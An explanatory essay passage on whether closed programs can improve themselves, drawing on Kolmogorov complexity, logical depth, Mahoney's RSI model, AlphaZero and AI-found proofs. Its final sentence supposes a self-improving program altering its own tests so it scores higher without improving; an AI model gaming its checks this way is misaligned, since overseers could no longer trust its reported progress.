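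In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make this point central to their case against self-improvement through self-training. They argue that imitating its own output gives a model no direction for improvement, and that a model which also judges its own output may only become more consistent with itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting decline as a fall in the entropy and Kolmogorov complexity of the training data. The non-increase law does not prevent this fall, because it limits only how far K can rise.

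Outside data can correct the drift. In the simple model that Zenil and colleagues use, a share αₛ of the data in round s comes from outside, and the original error shrinks after t rounds to the fraction

βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) ⋯ (1 − αₜ₋₁).

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Zenil and colleagues reject as too strong Zenil's earlier claim that degradation follows whenever the outside share tends to zero. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1/(t + 1) of the original error remains after t steps, so the error also goes to zero. But if the shares shrink faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains forever.

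AlphaZero improves without outside data in any round because it doesn't meet the assumption that training targets come only from the current model. Its move targets come from a search that applies the rules, and its result targets come from finished games. If the network overrates a position, losses from that position lower the estimate. The rules guarantee that each game gets the right score, but if neither side notices a strong reply, the results may keep supporting a wrong evaluation.

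AlphaZero can break this assumption and still run as a closed program, because the game's rules are part of its code and training never changes them. Zenil and colleagues use "closed" more narrowly, for a loop whose targets, evidence and judgements all come from the same family of models. They count formal rules, proof checkers and executable specifications as independent correction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that pure closed loops degrade. This is therefore plausible for imitation, but too broad if applied to every program that receives no input. The argument also does not cover Cowsik and colleagues' learner, whose targets come from running programs rather than from its own predictions.

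R-Zero is closer to the loop that Zenil and colleagues describe, but it still improved for four rounds. A majority vote can be more accurate than a single answer, so a model can improve by training on its own judgements until their errors outweigh the gains. Zenil and colleagues' argument shows that self-training isn't guaranteed to improve a model, but not that every such loop must get worse from the start.

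### What the rules leave open

Given enough time, a computation can work out anything that follows from the rules in its code, such as whether a chess opening is sound. AlphaZero trained without human games, yet during training it rediscovered the most common human openings and played them often. It could do so because many of the reasons for playing these openings follow from the rules of chess.

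How often people play an opening depends on their habits and history and cannot be derived from the rules. In shogi, AlphaZero frequently played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other, from which it deviated on the first move. More self-play could show more clearly which opening is better, but the program would need records of human games or some other outside source to learn which is more popular in Japan.

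The data processing inequality limits how much information a program can contain about human players, but it does not limit how usable that information is. Human players try to win, as AlphaZero does, so its trained network would help an observer with limited time predict their moves. An observer with unlimited time could get the same help from the rules alone. Neither observer could work out from these sources which opening a particular player learned as a child.

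Cowsik and colleagues make a similar distinction for language, between structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting, and facts about a particular world. Their learner can pick up a pattern from examples in its input text. After about eight examples of adding two numbers, it mostly gives the right sum. But however much self-play it did, it could not name a country's capital unless the name appeared in that text or someone had put it into the code.

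## Machine-found proofs: what a proof adds to its axioms

A theorem follows from its axioms much as the merits of a chess opening follow from the rules. In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines, so a program can check the proof without understanding it. Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language whose checker does this. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, shows how long such proofs can be. The theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. Anthropic's language model, Claude, spent 11 days writing a complete formal proof, which has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

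### Listing every proof

Because checking is mechanical, a short program can find a proof of any provable statement s:

1. List all strings of symbols, shortest first, and in alphabetical order within each length.
2. Check whether each string is a proof of s from the axioms.
3. Print the first one that is, and halt.

This program is a description of the proof it prints, and so

K(first proof of s) ≤ K(s) + |checker| + O(1),

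where the checker includes the axioms. If the checker fits into a megabyte, the first proof of Fermat's theorem has a K of at most about 8 million bits. At 40 characters per line, Claude's proof is about 4 billion bits long. The bound doesn't cover that particular proof, because many others may come before it on the list, and it could take a great many bits to say which one is meant. But any proof establishes the theorem, and the first one adds only a constant to the K of the axioms and the statement.

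This leaves out the time the search takes. Suppose the shortest proof is 10,000 symbols long (three to four printed pages) and uses an alphabet of 50 symbols. There are 50¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹⁰. A computer that had checked a billion billion strings per second since the Big Bang would have finished only those of up to 20 symbols.

Most of these strings break the rules of grammar or inference. But even if the rules left only two choices for each symbol, there would still be about 10³⁰¹⁰ candidates. The same computer could have tried about 2¹¹⁸ of them by now. For it to have found the proof by trying every candidate, prior knowledge would have to leave only about 118 bits of the proof undetermined, or one bit for every 85 symbols.

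Splitting the proof into lemmas, or intermediate theorems, makes the search much shorter. If the proof splits into 100 lemmas, each with a 100-symbol proof, and the program has their statements, it can search for the proofs one at a time. With two choices per symbol, this takes at most 100 × 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, which the computer would finish within about four million years. The remaining difficulty is guessing which lemmas will help, and experience with other proofs is valuable for this.

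A much faster general method for finding proofs might exist. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, recounts Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Gödel observed that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, it could replace mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions. Lance Fortnow gives the modern version of this point in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), writing that if P equalled NP, there would be an efficient way to find any proof that is not too long.

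Nobody knows such a method, but it is now less certain that brute force sets a lower limit. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving a standard kind of logical formula with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson writes that this lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. Fortnow expects that the algorithm behind the refutation will never beat existing solvers in practice.

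### How can a valid argument be informative?

Philosophers discussed a similar puzzle before anyone had defined K. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible case in which its premises are true. If information consists in ruling out cases, the conclusion of a valid argument never adds any, because it rules out only cases that the premises already rule out. Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction.

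Hintikka answered this in *Logic, Language-Games and Information* (1973) by distinguishing two kinds of information. He describes possible worlds by what someone could find by examining up to d individuals, one after another. Some of these descriptions contain contradictions that a routine test can detect, while others contain contradictions that appear only when one expands the description to cover more individuals.

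Surface information measures how much a sentence excludes among all the descriptions that pass the routine test. Depth information, which is unrelated to logical depth, measures how much it excludes among only the consistent descriptions. Deduction can't increase depth information, but it can increase surface information by showing that some descriptions that pass the test are inconsistent. No program can calculate depth information for every sentence, because no program can always determine whether a sentence containing "all" and "some" is consistent.

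Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi replied in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009) that Hintikka's account solves only part of the problem. In arguments that use only "and", "or", "not" and "if", surface and depth information coincide, so the account still makes these deductions uninformative. Yet checking such an argument can be very hard. A table of all cases for n basic sentences has 2ⁿ rows, and there is no fast general method unless P equals NP.

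They therefore grade arguments by how much "virtual information" they need, meaning temporary assumptions that go beyond the premises. Inferring B from "A or B" and "not A" needs no such assumption. Inferring C from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C" does. For example, one can suppose first A and then not-A, and see that C follows either way. An argument's grade is the depth to which such suppositions must be nested. For each fixed depth, a program can decide in polynomial time which conclusions follow, and at depth zero the time grows only with the square of the input's length. As the permitted depth increases, the exponent rises and the hierarchy approaches ordinary logic.

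D'Agostino and Floridi connect how informative a deduction is to how much computation it requires, as time-limited measures do. But their grades are not in bits, and they give no way to convert a grade into K^t or time-bounded entropy. Hintikka's theory is further from these measures because it has no time limit and depends instead on how many individuals a description covers.

K^t is also hard to apply to a single theorem, because whether a statement is true is one bit, and a program that contains the right bit is both short and fast, even if its author guessed. Unlike that bit, a formal proof lets anyone with a checker confirm the statement, so we have to apply K^t to the proof to measure what the long computation contributed. Under a time limit that allows checking but not searching, the shortest program that prints the proof may have to contain most of it, and nearly all of those bits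 are then computational depth.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

In September 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that it can. A fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it in motion. A vortex then spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without bound in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

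About 10,000 AI agents running at the same time found the proof. They exchanged messages, ran code and read from a stored copy of the internet. They finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents, and another model took 17 more hours to produce and verify the Lean version. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. The true number is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. Work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens of output. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates the computing cost at several million dollars.

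That is a tiny search compared with listing proofs. Even if each of the 130 billion tokens had been an entire string from the list, the agents would have got through only the strings of up to six symbols. They could find a long proof only because they started with a lot of mathematical knowledge.

Much of the proof's content came from people. The model had learned from human mathematics, and the most important ideas for this problem were recent. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's result drew heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many layers, each well behaved on its own, to build flows that blow up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize problem. The remaining task was to find a cascade of layers whose combined force was smooth enough.

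OpenAI's researchers also steered the search. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, asking some for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a counterexample. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. They later collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. During the run, they also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model.

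Another source of outside information is in dispute. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later connected the rumours to the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who had been using AI models, including OpenAI's, on related problems. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI tackled the proof after learning the specific method the pair were using. OpenAI denies this and says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It says de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out.

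We can't tell from the size of the computation how much such a hint would have helped, because even a few well-chosen bits can greatly shorten a search.

If the model's weights, the stored web pages and the researchers' instructions count as code, the whole run can be described as a closed program, but one that contains a large share of published mathematics. The run is therefore good evidence of how much computation can add to existing knowledge, but it gives little evidence of how far a program would get in 880,000 agent-hours starting from only the axioms.

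### Two proofs that VP differs from VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that the complexity classes VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI released its own a few hours later. The problem concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen numbers, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

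The determinant is the same sum as the permanent, except that half of the products have a minus sign. The determinant has a fast algorithm, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has none, at least using only additions and multiplications. The class VP contains the families of polynomials that a modest number of these operations can compute, and the permanent is among the hardest members of the larger class VNP.

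As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of a table with n rows requires at least

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. OpenAI's bound has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3, so it follows from Anthropic's. We can also write Anthropic's bound as n raised to the power c · (log n)^(1/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, but does so very slowly. If c were 1, the power would reach 10 only when n had about 300 digits. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the true cost could be far higher than either bound.

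Lean has checked every step of both proofs, to a standard that Aaronson considers well beyond what journals normally require, but it can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), Faisal reports that Anthropic's 70-page paper came with about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that when Anthropic released the paper, only AI readers had compared its claim with the formal theorem. OpenAI's version has 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's article. Fortnow, Aaronson and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, give no figures for the computing used to produce either proof.

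These results also build on human work. Valiant had shown that proving the permanent hard would be enough to separate the two classes. Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen to divide the problem into two cases. It handles one with an argument about matrix rank and the other by diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field. Aaronson's first impression was that OpenAI's proof uses similar methods.

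The theorem is a rare proof that a computation can't be done with less than a certain amount of computation. No one has similar proofs for the depth of pi's digits or the K^t of the chess table, and this theorem doesn't supply them. It applies to circuits that can only add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also inspect individual bits and use them to determine its next step. Fortnow writes that the result provides no technique for dealing with the full power of computation. It did raise Aaronson's confidence that P differs from NP from 95% to 96%.

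### What fixed axioms cannot prove

More computing time can uncover new proofs, but some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms. In the early 1970s, Chaitin showed that these include nearly all true statements that a particular string is complex. For any consistent axioms that a program can list and that are strong enough to describe computations, there is a constant L such that no proof from them establishes K(x) > L for any specific string x.

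The proof adapts the earlier argument against a K-calculator, replacing the calculator with a search through all proofs. Suppose a program of about 50,000 bits, including the axioms and the checker, searches for a proof that some string has a K of more than a million bits, then prints that string. If it succeeded, the program would be a far shorter description of the string. The program's run could be proved from the axioms step by step, so the axioms would lead to a contradiction. If they are consistent, the program searches forever, and L is not much more than 50,000 bits.

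Yet the axioms can prove, by the counting argument from the first section, that nearly all million-bit strings are far more complex than L, though they can't prove this for any particular string. Someone who tosses a coin a million times can be almost certain that the result is such a string, but no amount of computing will produce a proof of it from the axioms.

The limit also affects proofs that programs run forever. Suppose the axioms could prove this for every program of up to L bits that does run forever. One could then find a string that no program of that size prints, as with the digits of Omega, and prove that its K is above L. The limit rules out such a proof, so there is some program of at most L bits that runs forever but that the axioms cannot prove runs forever. The limit did not prevent the proofs of 2026, because their theorems follow from the usual axioms.

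A closed program can't get past the limit by adding new axioms as it runs. The whole process is still one program that lists theorems, so as long as those theorems are consistent, the same argument applies with a constant only slightly larger than the program's length. Outside data could raise the limit if they contained correct answers about which programs halt. But the program would have to accept answers that it could neither prove from its axioms nor confirm by waiting, since a program that hasn't halted yet might halt later.

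## A self-improving program scored by each measure

A program that adds axioms as it runs is still one program, so Chaitin's limit keeps applying to it. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, the programmer Matt Mahoney (2008) asked the SL4 mailing list for a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system keeps getting better at improving itself. One argument he gave against RSI makes a similar point about programs that rewrite their own code: a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. He drafted a model that September and published it in 2010.

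### Mahoney's model

Yampolskiy sets out the model in full in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015). A goal is a function G that gives every whole number a score. P(t) is the number that program P prints when it runs on input t for t steps, or 0 if it has not halted by then. P has the goal G if more time never lowers its score and enough additional time always raises it. Roughly, a program Q improves on P if both have the goal G and Q scores higher under the same time limits.

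The input −1 has a special role, because a program that receives it prints another program. P₁ is an RSI program if

Pᵢ₊₁ = Pᵢ(−1)

for every i, and each program in this endless sequence improves on the one before.

P₁ and the number n together determine Pₙ. A short controlling program can run P₁ on −1, run the resulting program on −1, and stop after n − 1 rounds. Hence

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log n + 2 log log n + O(1).

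After a billion rounds, K can have risen by at most about 40 bits plus a constant. The number of rounds, n, takes 30 bits to specify, marking where that number ends takes about ten more, and the constant covers the controlling program.

The claim in Mahoney's original list was slightly too strong. McCabe (2008), in a reply on the same mailing list, quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc in which a machine prints a copy of itself with the model number raised by one, and the copy does the same. All these machines differ, and only finitely many machines have a K below any given level, so some machine in the line must print a successor more complex than itself. This is consistent with the ceiling, because a single round can raise K by a constant, but the constants don't add up over many rounds, since n is enough to specify how many rounds there were. The same counting argument shows that K(Pₙ)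 is at least about log n for most n, so the ceiling is close to the true growth.

Yampolskiy concludes from Mahoney's result that an RSI program could gain only a very limited amount of knowledge in practice. The model shows little about how much better the later programs are. If the goal is to print large numbers and Pᵢ prints t + i, the sequence satisfies the definition, although nobody would call it an intelligence explosion. If Pᵢ instead prints 2ⁱ · t, the scores grow about a billionfold in 30 rounds, while K can rise by only about ten bits plus a constant. In the thread *A model of RSI*, Mahoney called his own example program "rather trivial" (quoted in a reply by Denis, 2008) and conceded that his definitions don't distinguish RSI from any simple program with a goal.

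### From little K to little improvement

Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from the ceiling only if a program's K is linked to its ability. But K does not reliably reflect even the order of successive versions. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove that in a deterministic system that never returns to an earlier state, the K of the state at time t differs from the K of the number t by at most a constant. Version 2¹⁰⁰ of an RSI program is by assumption better than all the versions before it, but it has a lower K than nearly all of them because a few characters are enough to write down its number.

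McCabe compares one PC with a billion PCs. Their K is similar, but their usefulness and computing power are not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) addresses a stronger argument, which starts from the halting problem. Suppose a program S decides whether other programs halt. One can write a program that runs S on its own code and then does the opposite of what S predicts. S must fail on this program, which is only a constant number of bits longer than S. No program can therefore settle the halting problem for all programs up to a length much greater than its own. According to the argument, a closed program can extend its range only by taking in outside data, because its K hardly rises.

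Yudkowsky replies that this does not follow, because a high K is necessary but not sufficient for settling the halting problem up to a high level. A program that stores a million random bits raises its K without gaining any mathematical knowledge. The bound is also far higher than we should expect a real program to reach. He expects that a Turing machine with 500 internal states would come nowhere near settling the halting problem for all 500-state machines, and he would be astonished if one settled it for all 50-state machines.

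A similar limit applies to prediction. For any program that guesses the next bit of a sequence, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of its guess. A short program can print that sequence by running the predictor and flipping each guess, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. But most sequences that people want to predict don't depend on the predictor in this way.

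The argument resurfaced online in 2023 in a different form. Let p₁ be the shortest program that predicts the world to a certain standard. No better predictor can be shorter, because it would also meet that standard and p₁ would not be the shortest. If the better predictor also has a noticeably higher K, p₁ cannot produce it without outside data. Critics replied that a program written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest at its level, so it could improve a great deal before the argument applied to it. A clumsy predictor can also have a higher K than an ideal one, since describing its particular mistakes takes extra bits. They added that a program can find a faster program that provably draws the same conclusions, and that most people would call this self-improvement.

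Running time matters even if p₁ is on the frontier. Without a time limit, universal search already solves every solvable problem with checkable answers, so there is nothing left to improve. With a limit of one second per answer, the shortest program that reaches a given score may be millions of bits long. The ceiling on K does not restrict that length, because a short, slow program can print a long, fast one.

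Yampolskiy also gives a proof by contradiction. Suppose R₁ cannot solve some problem, but rewrites itself into a version that can. The rewriting was then part of a solution, so R₁ could solve the problem after all. He infers that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be just as capable. The proof shows that a program can eventually do everything its successors can, but not that it can do so as quickly. The difference matters to a chess player who needs a move within a minute and has a program that will take five months to become strong.

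Self-improvement can also stop for reasons unrelated to K. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, considers an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites source code to run faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second another 3%. After a few more passes nothing would change, leaving a total gain of about 24%. The compiler stops improving because it has already made every kind of rewrite it can, although the ceiling on K would have allowed far more improvement.

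### A chess program before and after its long run

Consider a closed program that answers questions about chess endings with up to seven pieces. It starts with the rules, a table generator and a routine that searches ahead from a given position, which together fit within a megabyte. It then runs for months and writes a new version of itself, with the finished 18.4-terabyte table in place of the search. The new version also has a faster routine for finding entries, which the program chose by writing several and timing them. The figures below come from the seven-piece tables described earlier.

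| Measure | Before the run | After the run | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | at most 8 million bits | at most 8 million bits plus a constant | proved |
| Levin complexity, Kt | at most 8 million + 23 bits | at most 8 million + 63 bits | proved, up to a constant |
| Shannon entropy | 0 | 0 | proved |
| K^t, with a limit of one day | at most 8 million bits | up to 147 trillion bits | upper bounds proved, large rise plausible |
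| Computational depth at the same limit | at most 8 million bits | up to 147 trillion bits | upper bounds proved, large rise plausible |
| Logical depth at a significance level of 10 million bits | at most the time to copy a megabyte | up to about 10¹⁹ steps | upper bounds proved, large rise plausible |
| Epiplexity of its quick answers, for an outsider | at most about 8 million bits | up to 147 trillion bits, probably far less | upper bounds proved, some rise plausible |
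| Time to answer a hard question | up to months | a few seconds at most | known from existing tables |
| Information about facts independent of the code | none | none | proved |

"Proved" here means proved given the size of the code and the length of the run. Levin complexity barely changes because it counts running time only by its logarithm.

The large increases are unproven because each needs a lower bound that nobody has. The chess program's table, for example, is useful, but nobody can prove that it is deep. A closed program that constructed and stored one of the deep strings from the earlier counting argument would certainly raise the K^t of its memory while hardly changing K, but the string would have no evident use.

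The time needed to answer a question is the only direct measure of whether the chess program has improved, because a table of outcomes with every win and loss swapped would have the same logical depth as the correct table.

The epiplexity entries are for an outsider who sees the answers the program gives within a few seconds and has about as long to predict each one. Before the run, the outsider needs at most a copy of the search routine to predict the answers. After the run, the answers include endings that a short search cannot settle, so the outsider has to learn which features of a position make it a win. How much there is to learn depends on how many answers the outsider sees.

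It also depends on what the outsider already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes this point about simulated market crises. A risk model can learn from the simulated prices because it sees only the prices and must find a short description of them itself. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices conditional on that code can collapse. For the chess program, the outsider would also need enough time to run the generator.

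### Facts that the code does not determine

The last row of the table is what survives of the argument from K. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and seals the results in an envelope. Let X be the record of the tosses. Anyone who has P₁ and n can compute Pₙ, and so

K(X | P₁) ≤ K(X | Pₙ) + K(n) + O(1).

After a billion rounds, a description of X that uses Pₙ can be at most about 40 bits shorter than one that uses P₁, up to a constant. Any such saving would be luck, because the stopping round would have to suit the tosses, and the closed program has no access to them. The Shannon mutual information between the tosses and every later version is exactly zero.

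The same holds for a customer's address, the mass of a newly discovered particle or yesterday's weather, unless the code already determines them. A more intelligent successor could infer more from the code, but it would still need observations to learn what the code doesn't determine.

Yudkowsky distinguishes facts from mathematics in a similar way. By looking at the stars, an observer learns which part of the universe it is in, but learns little mathematics that it couldn't learn with its eyes closed by simulating an equally large universe, given unlimited memory.

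This limit applies to few real systems, because few are closed. As McCabe notes, the input to any real device is hugely complex. Mahoney estimates that about 10 million bits of genetic information are enough to build a human brain that can learn a billion bits. He offers this as a reason to think people could understand their own code. If those billion bits are incompressible, at least 99% of them must also come from experience.

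Mahoney excluded such cases on purpose. In the messages that Denis quotes, he doesn't count human education, evolution or economic growth as RSI. He reserves the term for improvement without outside information, which would include books on how to write books. His ceiling therefore applies to RSI by definition, but not to many of the ways systems actually improve.

### Depth, running time and the busy beaver function

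By the slow growth law, a process can add only about as much logical depth as the time it runs, apart from a shift in the significance level. The number of times a program rewrites itself therefore matters only through the time the rewrites take. A program that rewrites itself a billion times, at one microsecond per rewrite, can gain at most about 17 minutes of depth.

A low K also rules out unlimited depth. If a closed program of k bits halts, its output x has a K of at most k bits, up to a constant. The busy beaver function limits how long the shortest program for x can run before it halts, so the depth of x is at most about the busy beaver value for k. For the nth version of a program that never stops, the limit is the busy beaver value for k + log n plus smaller terms.

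But the busy beaver function outgrows every computable function, so nobody can calculate this limit for programs of realistic length. The limit is also too high to matter in practice. A loop that counts to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ can be written in a few dozen characters, but no computer could finish running it. For any program longer than a few hundred bytes, the available time and energy run out long before depth reaches the limit.

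### A civilisation simulated from 400 bits

*Complexity and Intelligence* illustrates how high these limits are. Yudkowsky imagines a short program with unlimited memory that simulates a universe. Life evolves on one of its planets, develops science, spreads through the galaxies and, over a very long time, builds a network of superintelligences. The program then gives them a mathematical problem and a way to send back an answer.

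Everything this civilisation has discovered adds nothing to the K of the whole, which is at most the length of the program, or 400 bits in his example. The person who wrote the program has a far higher K, because specifying one particular human brain takes many bits. Specifying a single mind within the simulated civilisation also takes many bits, so that mind has a higher K than the whole civilisation, even though it would be less powerful.

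The 400-bit figure is a guess, since nobody has written such a program or knows how short it could be. The example doesn't depend on the exact number. If any short program can produce intelligent life, then something with a low K can be more capable than people can easily imagine.

The halting bound still applies to the civilisation. If it answers questions about which programs halt, the whole simulation acts as a solver of about 400 bits, so it must fail on some program only slightly longer. Yudkowsky expects it to fail much earlier. Another program of similar length might produce a second civilisation, and the first might be unable to predict whether that program ever halts.

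He also asks for the largest n at which humanity's descendants, given unlimited space and time, could agree on the longest run of any halting Turing machine with n states. He guesses 15, or perhaps 20, but not 100. He takes the theorems about closed systems to show only that a self-improving mind without outside input cannot exceed limits of this kind. He adds that a program on a laptop would in practice be much more limited.

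### Can the structure of later versions keep growing?

Although K and depth have such high limits, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues show that the later versions of a closed program can become steadily more structured only in a restricted sense. They call growth open-ended under a measure if, after any moment, the measure is eventually higher than it was then. This is trivial for K, because a program that lists all strings in order achieves it. Their strong version of the definition also rules out large drops in between.

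The main theorem concerns a system that has to keep adapting to its environment. The system counts as adapted at a given time if a short program can work out the state of the environment from the state of the system. The theorem uses measures that give random strings a low value, such as sophistication and a version of logical depth that uses the busy beaver function to convert steps into bits. If a computable system shows strong open-ended growth under these measures at the times when it is adapted, no program can compute the sequence of those times.

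The core of the proof is easy to apply to Mahoney's model:

1. Let F be the fixed rule that turns the number n into version Pₙ. In this model, F gives a result for every n.
2. Anyone who has Pₙ can recover n by running the rounds until Pₙ appears. If all versions differ, a much shorter description of Pₙ would therefore give a much shorter description of n.
3. Most numbers have no such description. For these n, the rule F and the number n together are nearly the shortest description of Pₙ.
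4. F contains the structure in this description, and n is only data. At a suitable significance level, the sophistication of Pₙ is therefore at most about the length of F.

Every round of Mahoney's sequence brings an improvement, so a program can trivially list the times of improvement. The sophistication of his programs therefore can't grow steadily. It keeps returning to a level set by the original code, apart from a term that grows like log log n. Highly structured versions may still appear at special rounds, for example when n is a busy beaver value, but no program can list infinitely many of them.

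The theorem places little limit on useful work, because such work barely raises a program's sophistication. The chess program could finish its table and a thousand larger ones, and its sophistication would still not exceed the length of its code. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues have proved the theorem only for measures that, like sophistication, allow unlimited computing time. They conjecture that it also holds for Bennett's logical depth, but note that his method for constructing deep strings is an obstacle.

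A system based on Chaitin's model of evolving programs, which search for ever larger busy beaver values, satisfies the strong definition of growth. But running it exactly would require answers to the halting problem, so no closed program can do it.

### Which measure do recent arguments use?

Several papers from 2026 give new versions of the argument that a closed system cannot keep improving. Their conclusions depend heavily on how they measure information.

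Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, use plain K to measure a system that keeps replacing its formal language and axioms. A fixed rule and a fixed starting point determine the system's whole history, so after n replacements the history's K has grown by at most 2 log n bits plus a constant. They assume that open-ended intelligence adds at least c new bits at every step, even when the earlier history is used to describe the next step. If c is one bit, the history's K must be at least a billion bits after a billion steps, but the fixed rule lets it grow by only about 60 bits, so no closed system can be open-ended in this sense.

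The proof is sound, but the result depends mostly on the assumption. A system could, at each step, add the statement that its current axioms are consistent. If they are, each new system proves something that the previous one could not, and this can go on forever. Yet the history has a tiny K, so the process doesn't count as open-ended. A system that instead tossed a coin at each step to choose between an undecidable statement and its negation would add about one bit to K each time. The theorem also covers a weaker form of the assumption, which this system would satisfy even though its choices were arbitrary.

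Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed program, such as a pseudorandom generator, can produce endless apparent novelty, and they restrict their claim to incompressible information. They look for it in groups of agents that share a permanent memory. A system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, and an unlimited memory prevents this. But if the agents are deterministic and only they write to the memory, agents and memory together are still one closed program with the same ceiling on K. Information beyond that ceiling has to come from the environment or from chance.

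*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) uses Shannon's mutual information instead. If a model learns only from data it generates, its information about the target cannot increase, by the data processing inequality. In practice, finite samples and approximation errors usually make it fall. The argument does not apply to loops that include fresh human data, feedback from an environment, or a fixed verifier independent of the model.

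This exception makes the result compatible with self-play, where the rules of chess count as an outside signal. When the rules are part of the system, as in Mahoney's model, the total cannot rise, but it already includes everything that follows from the rules. Mutual information also requires the target to be uncertain in Shannon's sense. Whether a theorem follows from given axioms isn't random, so the mutual information is zero before and after someone finds a proof.

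Wang and colleagues, who studied the R-Zero loop, also argue on information-theoretic grounds that a closed loop cannot add information on its own, which they call Generative Containment. But their rule for when to stop training relies on a small language model with limited computing power, so it can detect something new even when the total information is constant.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* uses description length as a threshold rather than a ceiling. It draws on John von Neumann's idea from the late 1940s that automata below a certain complexity can produce only simpler ones, while those above it can produce more complex ones. The paper suggests measuring that threshold by the length of the shortest description of an automaton that can reproduce itself, and proposes a similar threshold for language models that can inspect themselves. Von Neumann's idea is consistent with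 the K ceiling if "more complex" means more capable, which is partly what he meant.

Finzi and colleagues argue in the other direction, using time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. Zenil and colleagues are sceptical about self-training but agree that the classical ceilings cannot settle the question. They write that the theory "bounds information; it does not erase computational depth". They define accessible information as the most that any procedure can extract from fixed data within a given budget.

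In their example, the data are a list of n cells, one of which contains a 1 while the rest contain 0. The whole list determines the position of the 1, which is worth log n bits. An observer who inspects only b cells learns on average

log n − ((n − b)/n) · log(n − b)

bits. With 1,024 cells, checking half of them gives 5.5 bits and checking all of them gives 10. The data never change, and no information theorem is violated, but the observer knows more after doing more work. A closed program can gain accessible information in the same way, up to the total that its code contains.

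Zenil and colleagues see a different difficulty for broad self-improvement. The rules of chess give a program a fixed standard of success. A program meant to improve at everything would also have to improve its own tests, and if it changes them, it may score higher without becoming any better.
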